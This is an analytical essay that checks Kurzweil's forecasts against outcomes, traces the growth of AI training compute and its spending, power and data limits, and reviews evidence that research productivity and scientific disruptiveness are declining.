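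The model also requires spending on computing to grow exponentially for as long as the acceleration lasts. Such spending has outgrown the economy for decades, with computers, software and office equipment rising from 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000. It cannot do so indefinitely, because its share cannot exceed 100%. The model also assumes that new knowledge never gets harder to find, but chip makers have needed a rapidly growing number of researchers to keep Moore's law going.

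### Forecasts for computing hardware

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In most of his hardware forecasts, he predicted when computers would reach that speed at a given price.

| Forecast made in 2001 | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
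| IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer reaches 10^15 calculations per second | 2005 | 2.8 × 10^14 in late 2006; another machine reached 10^15 in 2008 |
| A supercomputer matches one brain | 2010 | 2012 or 2013, depending on whether one uses theoretical or measured speed |
| $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain | 2023 | Not yet; between about 2031 and 2036 at the current rate |
| $1,000 buys the capacity of all human brains | 2049 | Not yet due; around 2090 at the current rate |

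The third forecast is the most important, and Epoch AI's data allow a rough test of it. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a measure in which an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight. In today's money, $1,000 from 2001 is about $1,850, which buys roughly 3 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, about a sixtieth of Kurzweil's figure. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full calculation, the result would be about an eighth of his figure. The test overstates what the money buys by ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer, but it may also understate it by ignoring consumer graphics cards, which are often better value than data-centre chips.

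On an exponential trend, Kurzweil's error of a factor of sixty amounts to a delay of about a decade. A prediction in 2001 that progress was about to stop would have been much further out. However, the acceleration he predicted did not happen. The formula he fitted to the twentieth century has computing power per dollar growing by nearly 80% a year in 2000 and about 120% in 2025, compared with the actual 49%. His later dates therefore look worse than his earlier ones.

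The result also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Cotra's central estimate is twenty times lower than Kurzweil's, and would put the $1,000 brain only a few years away. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses 10^18, fifty times higher than Kurzweil's. At 49% growth a year, a thousandfold error would delay the result by 17 years. Kurzweil put the delay at only about nine years because he assumed growth would accelerate, so he didn't think such differences mattered much.

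Kurzweil was more accurate about one software capability. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, and language models could do this well by the early 2020s. They could do so before $1,000 bought as much computing power as he estimated the human brain has, so that hardware milestone was a poor guide to what machines would be able to do.

### Forecasts for the economy

Kurzweil's economic forecasts failed almost completely. He wrote that the economy's underlying growth rate would continue to double about every decade. He said policymakers then treated 3.5% as the safe maximum growth rate for the United States. Doubling from that rate implies 7% growth by 2011, 14% by 2021 and about 20% now. US growth has averaged roughly 2% a year since 2000.

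Kurzweil also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the worst recession since the 1930s came a few years later. He calculated that share prices should triple once investors understood exponential growth, which would add $40 trillion to the world's wealth. He expected investors to accept this over several years and push the market up as they did, but US shares fell by about 40% in the next two years.

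Kurzweil's main evidence was the productivity boom of the late 1990s, including one quarter in which output per hour grew at an annual rate of 5.3%. The boom had ended by about 2005.

More generally, Kurzweil could be roughly right about computers and so wrong about the economy because economic output does not grow in proportion to computing power. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States rose about a trillionfold between the middle of the twentieth century and 2005. But as calculations get cheaper, people use them for less valuable purposes, so the trillionth calculation adds far less than the first. The effect on the whole economy also depends on computers' share of capital, which was still only 2.3% in 2000. Nordhaus later turned this reasoning into a set of tests for whether a growth explosion is approaching.

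### Lists of historic milestones

Kurzweil relies mostly on the dates of major events to argue that all technology is accelerating, as evolution did before it. The first cells took billions of years to develop, the main kinds of animal took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early inventions such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a major change took a century or two, and by 2001, he thought, only a few years.

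Karnofsky more simply counts pages in Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, which begins in 4 million BC. The years after 1500 make up about 0.01% of the time covered but fill 553 of the book's 654 pages, or 85%. Population growth explains part of this, but by the usual estimates only about a quarter of all the people who have ever lived were born after 1500.

Such counts may be biased toward the present because people remember and record recent events in more detail. Asimov's first entries include stone tools, fire and art, while his last pages include Halley's comet and warm superconductivity. Both were in the news shortly before the book came out in 1989, and a historian writing in 2500 seems very unlikely to list either alongside fire.

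This bias can produce the appearance of acceleration by itself. Suppose a writer picks milestones from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago because people remember less of the distant past. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before. Progress then seems to be accelerating towards a climax at about the time of writing, and a writer with the same habits in 1900 would have found a climax around 1900.

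Karnofsky concedes that reference works may favour the recent past, but he thinks the overall picture is right, partly because economic growth shows a similar pattern. His claim could be true even if the bias is large, since it only requires that the last 500 years brought more advances than the several million years before them. Kurzweil's claim is more vulnerable because it requires the pace to have kept rising within the past few centuries and decades, where the bias distorts the record most.

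People who compile lists of milestones also have to decide what counts as one event. Counting farming, pottery and weaving as one milestone but radio, television and the internet as three makes the gaps between recent milestones shorter. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled a widely used list of "canonical milestones" from thirteen sources, one of them his own, and his dates are generally averages over clusters of events.

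Modis uses the same kind of data as Kurzweil but rejects his conclusion. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that the S-curve Modis fits to his milestones is steepest around 1990. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so only later data can distinguish the two. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis writes that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. His S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology.

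This test is fairer than most because it compares forecasts with later events, but Modis also decides which events count, and it usually takes decades to see which inventions mattered most. A defender of Kurzweil could nominate the smartphone (2007), gene editing with CRISPR (2012) and the design behind modern language models (2017), which all fall quite close to the three forecast dates.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis also accuses Kurzweil of failing to check his data carefully or estimate their uncertainty. In a later book, Kurzweil answered the charge of selective dating by combining fifteen lists of events from different compilers, including Modis. The lists disagree about particular events and dates but scatter around the same line. This addresses the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but it does much less to rule out recency bias, because nearly all the compilers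 lived in the twentieth century and would have shared it.

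## The growth of AI training compute since 2010

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a large set of examples. The number of operations this takes is the model's training compute, which for leading models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. AI chips now offer only about 49% more computation per dollar each year, and spending cannot support the much faster growth in training compute for long. Several writers conclude that transformative AI is more likely to arrive while that growth lasts than in any later period of similar length.

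### How researchers estimate training compute

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates it in one of three ways. The most precise uses the model's number of parameters and the amount of training text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

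The second method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the length of training. For example, 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer discloses too little for either method, researchers can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. These estimates can't be used to study how compute affects ability, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

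Estimates of training compute can have large errors. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but it labels the figure speculative and gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Because compute grows so quickly, a fourfold error moves a model by only about a year along the trend.

Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is a 25-fold rise in 2.3 years, or about fourfold per year. If the true ratio were half or twice as large, the yearly factor would be 3.0 or 5.4.

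### A fast trend that has not accelerated

The table gives the trends Epoch AI found in data up to May 2024. A model is "notable" if researchers cite it heavily, it set a record on a recognised test, it matters historically or many people use it.

| Models | Start of period | Yearly factor | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 |
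| Ten largest at the time of release | 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | 2020 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |

Language models grew fastest because they started small, and they slowed once they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. The slowdown among the ten largest models around 2018 may have a similar cause. Before then, researchers were using only a small part of the computing power available to them, so they could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they had to build dedicated clusters of chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

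The researchers also tested whether growth was hyperbolic by redrawing their sample a thousand times and comparing a hyperbolic curve with a plain exponential each time. The hyperbola did better in 24% of the samples for all notable models, and in none for the ten largest models. Training compute has therefore grown very fast, but the largest models show no sign of the accelerating growth that Kurzweil predicted for computing.

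It is hard to tell whether the trend has continued since Grok 4. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If training compute had kept growing four to five times a year, the record would have reached roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. If nobody had in fact trained a larger model, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged only 2.5 times a year.

A larger run was possible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Half that many H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days, would perform 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. But Epoch AI has little information about closed models after early 2025, so the best-documented part of the trend ends there.

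### More money, more chips and longer runs

Since 2018, according to Epoch AI, the number of chips in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of training by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, larger clusters account for about two fifths of the growth, longer training for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. Multiplied together, the three factors imply that training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, rather than the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly, because Epoch lacks some of these figures for many models.

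In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. If compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, computation per dollar must have grown by a factor of about 1.75 a year. Spending therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the growth in compute. The gain per dollar is higher than the current trend in chip prices, probably in part because developers switched from 32-bit to 16-bit and then 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster. Developers can halve the number of bits only a few more times.

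Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that each year from 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold, their cost grew 1.9-fold and their power use doubled. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with about 28,000 AI chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion. Training compute grew fourfold a year, faster than cluster performance, and longer training runs made up most of the difference.

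Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot upgrade during the run. If useful computing power grows at a continuous annual rate g, a run of L years performs an amount of useful computation proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. If useful computing power triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the best length is about 11 months. If it grows tenfold every year, the best length is about five months.

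Epoch AI used a model of this kind and concluded that overall compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. If training runs stopped getting longer, a growth factor of 4.2 would fall to about 2.7.

### Better algorithms

Developers have also learned to get the same result from less compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. The yearly gain could therefore be as low as 1.8 times or as high as 5.3.

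Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With physical compute growing 4.2 times a year, effective compute would grow between 8 and 22 times a year, with about 10 as a reasonable middle figure. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a similar best guess of about 100,000 times over the four years after GPT-4. He adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means making better use of a trained model, such as by letting it reason step by step or use software tools.

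Multiplying growth in physical compute by algorithmic progress treats the two as independent, which they aren't. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that people with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in large models. If growth in physical compute slowed, algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

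### The argument from a brief scale-up

In the same interview, Shulman uses this growth to argue that the present is an unusually likely time for AI to match human abilities. He doesn't know how much compute that would take, but he is confident that it is more than a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute and less than a brute-force repetition of evolution would need. He spreads his probability roughly evenly over the powers of ten between those limits. The chance of reaching the required amount in a given year then depends on how many powers of ten developers cover in that year.

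For most of AI's history, training compute grew slowly because budgets stayed about the same and compute grew only as fast as chips improved. Shulman says that since 2010 it has moved through the powers of ten about four times as fast. He expected it to cover, over the following ten years or so, about half of the remaining range of compute that might be needed for advanced AI. He therefore put the chance of advanced AI arriving in that period at about half, provided that it ever arrives.

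If the remaining range covers R powers of ten and compute multiplies by m each year, the chance in the first year is log₁₀(m)/R. Ten years of growth at 4.5 times a year covers 6.5 powers of ten, so Shulman's "half" implies R is about 13 and the chance is 5% a year. If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, m would be about 1.5 and the chance would fall to 1.4%.

Aschenbrenner, who once thought it unreasonable to single out one decade, makes the same case in an addendum subtitled "It's this decade or bust". He argues that developers are currently making several one-time gains, such as raising AI's share of the economy and redesigning chips for AI work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel* that energy, chip factories and the share of output available for training will all run short by 2028, or 2030 at the latest.

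Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked at Epoch AI, draw a more cautious conclusion from the same facts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, they suggest that AI has gained about one major new ability with each thousandfold increase in compute. An increase of that size takes between four and five years if compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, but 17 years if it grows by a factor of 1.5. If AI still lacks several such abilities when spending levels off, AI could take many decades to match people.

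This argument depends on spreading probability evenly over the powers of ten. Nobody has measured where the threshold is, and the limits Shulman chose largely determine the result. If the remaining range were 26 powers of ten rather than 13, the yearly chance would halve. If today's methods lack an idea that compute can't supply, the date depends on when somebody finds it, and fast scaling may do little to bring that forward. The argument is therefore more useful for comparing the chance during the scale-up with the chance in later years than for estimating either one.

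Developers have already covered part of the range of training compute where the threshold might have been, without reaching it. On Cotra's central estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. GPT-4 used about twenty times as much in training, and Grok 4 about five hundred times. Shulman says that in the 2000s he would have given some probability to a threshold near 10^25 FLOP, which both models passed. That probability now has to move to higher amounts of compute, so the argument still holds, but anyone who expected success at the brain's level of compute was wrong.

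### How long spending can keep growing

Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the 2026 figure at nearly $700 billion and notes that some of it pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather than chips.

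World output at market exchange rates is about $120 trillion, so the four firms' plans come to 0.6% of it. To reach 10%, their share has to grow by a factor of about 16.6. If their spending keeps rising by 77% a year and world output by 5% before inflation is removed, then

(1.77/1.05)^t = 16.6

and t is 5.4 years, which means they would reach 10% in about 2031 or 2032. Less than five years later they would be spending the whole of world output. Even 10% would be hard to reach, since the world invests only about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to roads.

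If compute kept growing at its old rate, AI spending would run out of room to grow sooner. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI by all firms to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. For total compute to quadruple every year while chips improved by 49% a year, spending would have to multiply by 2.7 each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass 10% of world output in 2030.

The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the industry's total for a while if they take a larger share of its chips. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world total and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches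 about 80% in five.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Lenders and investors don't seem to be the immediate obstacle to further growth, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which examined Anthropic's plans.

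Once spending reaches its limit, compute will keep growing, but more slowly. Firms that spend a constant amount each year still add chips faster than they retire them for some time, and each generation of chips provides more computation per dollar. That limit would also rise if AI made the whole economy grow much faster, but the transformation would already have begun by then.

### Power, chips and data

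A shortage of power could limit growth before a shortage of money does. Pilz and colleagues calculated that, if the trends they found continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but were more doubtful about the power, because 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site uses that much.

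Power supply has kept up so far. The largest cluster used 300 megawatts in March 2025, and doubling every year would have brought that to about 850 megawatts by September 2026. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list at that time, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. The difficulty after this is mostly in supplying so much power to one site, since 9 gigawatts is only about 2% of average electricity use in the United States. Developers could avoid this by spreading one training run over several sites, but the sites would then have to exchange huge amounts of data.

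AI chips are currently scarce. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting them had risen by about 30% by May 2026, and Axios found that even record investment was not meeting demand. But production is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025. A single cluster of two million chips should therefore be possible in 2030, as long as developers are willing to divert them from paying customers.

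The limit set by the supply of text is easier to calculate. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about fifty times Grok 4's training compute, and the largest models would reach it in early 2028 if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

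Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out" for lack of data, but he expected developers to overcome this by having models practise. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. Developers have since widely adopted this approach. xAI suggested at Grok 4's launch that the model's training had used about as much compute for trial-and-error practice as for learning from text. Practice works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so data may still limit progress in other work.

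### What the compute has bought

Single tests of AI ability soon become too easy, so Epoch AI combines many of them in its Capabilities Index. The method comes from school testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty together. The expected score on a test rises along an S-curve as the system's ability increases relative to the test's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the calculation uses no information about dates or compute, so a steady rise in the index reflects the test scores rather than an assumption of steady progress.

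GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 16 points a year between the last two, though no developer disclosed a training run larger than Grok 4's in that period. Either some developers trained larger models without disclosing it, or better algorithms and more practice produced much of the gain. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without the compute figures. The index also has no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 167 doesn't correspond to any particular increase in useful work.

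METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a more concrete measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the length doubled about eight times in three years.

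METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set contains too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for some recent models by up to 20%. A model that succeeds half the time on a long task may still be of little use to an employer who can't easily tell which attempts succeeded.

Some economic models nevertheless treat compute as directly determining how much work AI can do. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) assumes that the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute, and calculates the effect on output and investment. According to its documentation, the model leaves out the supply and quality of data, reduces all algorithmic progress to one number and assumes a fixed list of tasks. The user also has to choose how much compute full automation requires, which nobody knows.

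Tests on real work show more directly how far models still have to go. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Capabilities Index.

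## Research effort and the rate of new ideas

The world has far more researchers than it had in 1950, but technology doesn't seem to be advancing any faster. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that research effort in the United States rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Total factor productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the beginning. The claim that technical progress has sped up since 1950 therefore needs evidence other than the growth in research effort.

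Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, because a head count would treat the best and worst researchers alike. They divide US investment in research and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of these workers the money could hire. The figure for the whole economy includes the cost of making software, books and films, and leaves out research done abroad, which American firms also use. The economists think reasonable corrections would not change the basic result.

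### Patents, papers and physical results

Some measures of research output have grown quickly. The US patent office granted about 43,000 patents for inventions in 1950, 62,000 in 1980 and 350,000 in 2020. That is growth of 1.2% a year over the first thirty years and 4.4% over the next forty. Productivity grew fastest before 1973, when the number of patents was growing more slowly, so patent counts are a poor guide to technical progress. American courts became more favorable to patent owners in the 1980s, and many firms now collect patents for use in bargaining with rivals.

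The number of scientific papers has also grown. Cancer publications increased 4% a year between 1975 and 2006, and those reporting clinical trials increased 8.5% a year. But a paper is stronger evidence of research effort than of useful results, so Bloom and colleagues count medical papers as effort and measure results by how much longer people live.

Physical results are harder to inflate, and most of them have improved at a steady or falling rate:

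- US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year.
- The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014.
- The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States showed little trend from 1970 to the early 2010s, though it has since risen to around 50 in most years.
- US life expectancy rose 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century, but only 1.8 years per decade after 1950.

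All four measures are imperfect. Yields depend on weather and fertiliser as well as seeds. A count of drugs gives a cure for a deadly disease the same weight as a tenth drug for high blood pressure, and chip density leaves out improvements in energy efficiency. Still, it would be odd for all four to miss the same acceleration.

### How research productivity fell

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as

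research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

In most of their cases, an "idea" is whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage. If raising crop yields by 2% a year once took 1,000 researchers and now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. For drugs they count approvals instead, and for diseases, years of life saved.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
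|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none; it rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
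| Cancer, by all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |

The best-known result is that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. That estimate uses the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Other ways of deciding which of their research to count give estimates from 8 to 26 times. Missing much of the early research would overstate the increase, so the economists included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

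The medical results are less consistent. Research productivity for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas can become easier to find before they become harder. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. These figures rely on five-year survival after diagnosis. Earlier diagnosis improves that rate even when patients die at the same age as before, so the spread of screening may have exaggerated both the rise and the fall.

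Research productivity across the US economy has halved every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Most of the 41-fold fall in productivity reflects a 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The economy-wide figure matters because research productivity could decline in every established field without progress in general getting harder. People keep opening new fields, as engineers did when they moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors.

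### What counts as one idea

These results depend on defining ideas as percentage gains. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that chips gained transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If one idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold. They also object that Bloom and colleagues used fixed gains for life expectancy because it rose linearly, but used percentage gains for crop yields, which also rose linearly.

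The complaint about inconsistency is fair, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. But a fixed number of transistors is a strange unit. Intel's first processor had about 2,300, and adding 2,300 to a modern chip with tens of billions would make almost no difference. Even under the critics' definition, in which one idea adds a fixed number of bushels per acre, research productivity in corn fell about 23-fold. Percentage gains are the right unit for asking whether growth is speeding up, though they can't show whether researchers have become less inventive.

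Guzey and colleagues are more convincing when they criticize total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. Much research aims at cleaner air or better weapons, which barely affect measured productivity.

### The idea production function

Economists describe the link between research and technology with an idea production function:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount added to it each year, and L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the yearly gain, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder each percentage gain becomes as technology advances. Dividing by A gives

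growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

Both equations leave out a constant that depends on the units. If research effort stays the same, growth fades when β is positive, holds steady when β is zero and accelerates when β is negative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work by Bloom and colleagues as evidence of this fading in industries from farming to semiconductors.

Suppose that β is 3, λ is 1 and 1,000 researchers now raise technology by 1% a year. If their number never changes, growth falls to 0.5% after 33 years and to 0.25% after 100. By then technology has improved by 59%, and because 1.59³ is about 4, each further percentage gain takes four times as much work as at the start. To keep growth at 1% for all 100 years, the country would need about 20,000 researchers by the end, because technology would be 2.7 times as advanced and 2.7³ is about 20.

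For growth to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which requires

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of L) / β

With λ set at 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 3.4 for the US economy and 0.2 for computer chips. Each doubling of chip density therefore makes researchers 13% less productive, while each doubling of technology in the whole economy makes them about 90% less productive. Research productivity in chips fell so far because chip density doubled more than twenty times in 43 years, which required the industry to hire researchers very quickly.

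Assuming that λ is 1 probably makes ideas look harder to find than they are. If λ were 0.5, the 23-fold rise in US research effort would have had the same effect as only a 4.8-fold rise without duplication. Research productivity would still have fallen greatly, but by a factor of about 8.5 rather than 41.

The equation also implies that productivity growth should slow as population growth does. The US population grew about 1.2% a year while research effort grew 4.3%, so most of the extra effort came from devoting a larger share of the country's resources to research. That share can't rise forever, and once it levels off, research effort can grow only about as fast as the population. If growth in research effort fell to 0.5% a year, the formula with β at 3.4 implies that productivity growth would eventually drop from about 1.3% a year to 0.15%, taking about 28 years to fall by half. Davidson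 considers stagnation this century highly plausible for this reason, although China, India and other countries could keep adding researchers for decades before the limit applies worldwide.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Other researchers have tried to judge new work by how later authors use it. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that both papers and patents had become much less disruptive over the decades. They reasoned that a disruptive paper makes older work obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. Their CD index, which they calculated for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, is

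CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of works published in the next five years that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If these are 60, 30 and 10, the score is 0.3. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

A paper with no references automatically scores 1 if anybody cites it, because B and R are then zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a fault in plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored 1 out of the *Nature* paper's charts, though not out of its averages. Most works with that score had no references in the databases, but when they checked random samples of these, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did contain references. Such errors were more common in older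 records, so average scores fell as record-keeping improved. After they removed the works that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) by adjusting for missing references, which alone raise a paper's score by 0.69. They still found a statistically significant decline, with papers from 1969 scoring 0.013 lower than papers from 1945. That difference looks small on a scale from −1 to 1, but Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* that the full decline is as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. This might mean that the decline matters, or that the index barely distinguishes great papers from ordinary ones.

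Wu and colleagues list 105 studies, and most of them report a decline. The list is less independent than it seems, because Park, Leahey and Funk are among its five authors and many of the studies use the same few citation databases. Studies that avoid citations are better evidence. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. But AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and a study of papers from 1995 to 2015 found no meaningful trend after adjusting for other changes.

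The average disruption score can fall even if the number of breakthroughs doesn't. According to a study of 41 million papers, the share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. That study also relies on citations. If it is right, science has kept producing breakthroughs at a constant rate while the number of papers has grown rapidly, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues found for the economy.

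### Gordon and the inventions of 1870 to 1970

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the slowdown comes from the kind of inventions now being made. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, the car, running water, the telephone and modern medicine transformed daily life in the century after 1870, and that many of these gains can happen only once. After a family gets a tap, it no longer has to carry water, so that labor can't be saved again. Airliners fly no faster now than they did around 1960. Computers have mostly changed entertainment, communication and office work, which are a smaller part of life. Bloom and colleagues note that Gordon considers the productivity boom of 1996 to 2004 temporary.

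US life expectancy rose twice as fast before 1950 as afterwards, which supports him. But the highest female life expectancy of any country rose by a steady 2.4 years per decade from 1840 to around 2000, so some of the American slowdown may have had causes specific to the United States. He expected US output per hour to grow 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. That forecast looks too low so far, because output per hour has grown nearly twice as fast since the end of 2019.

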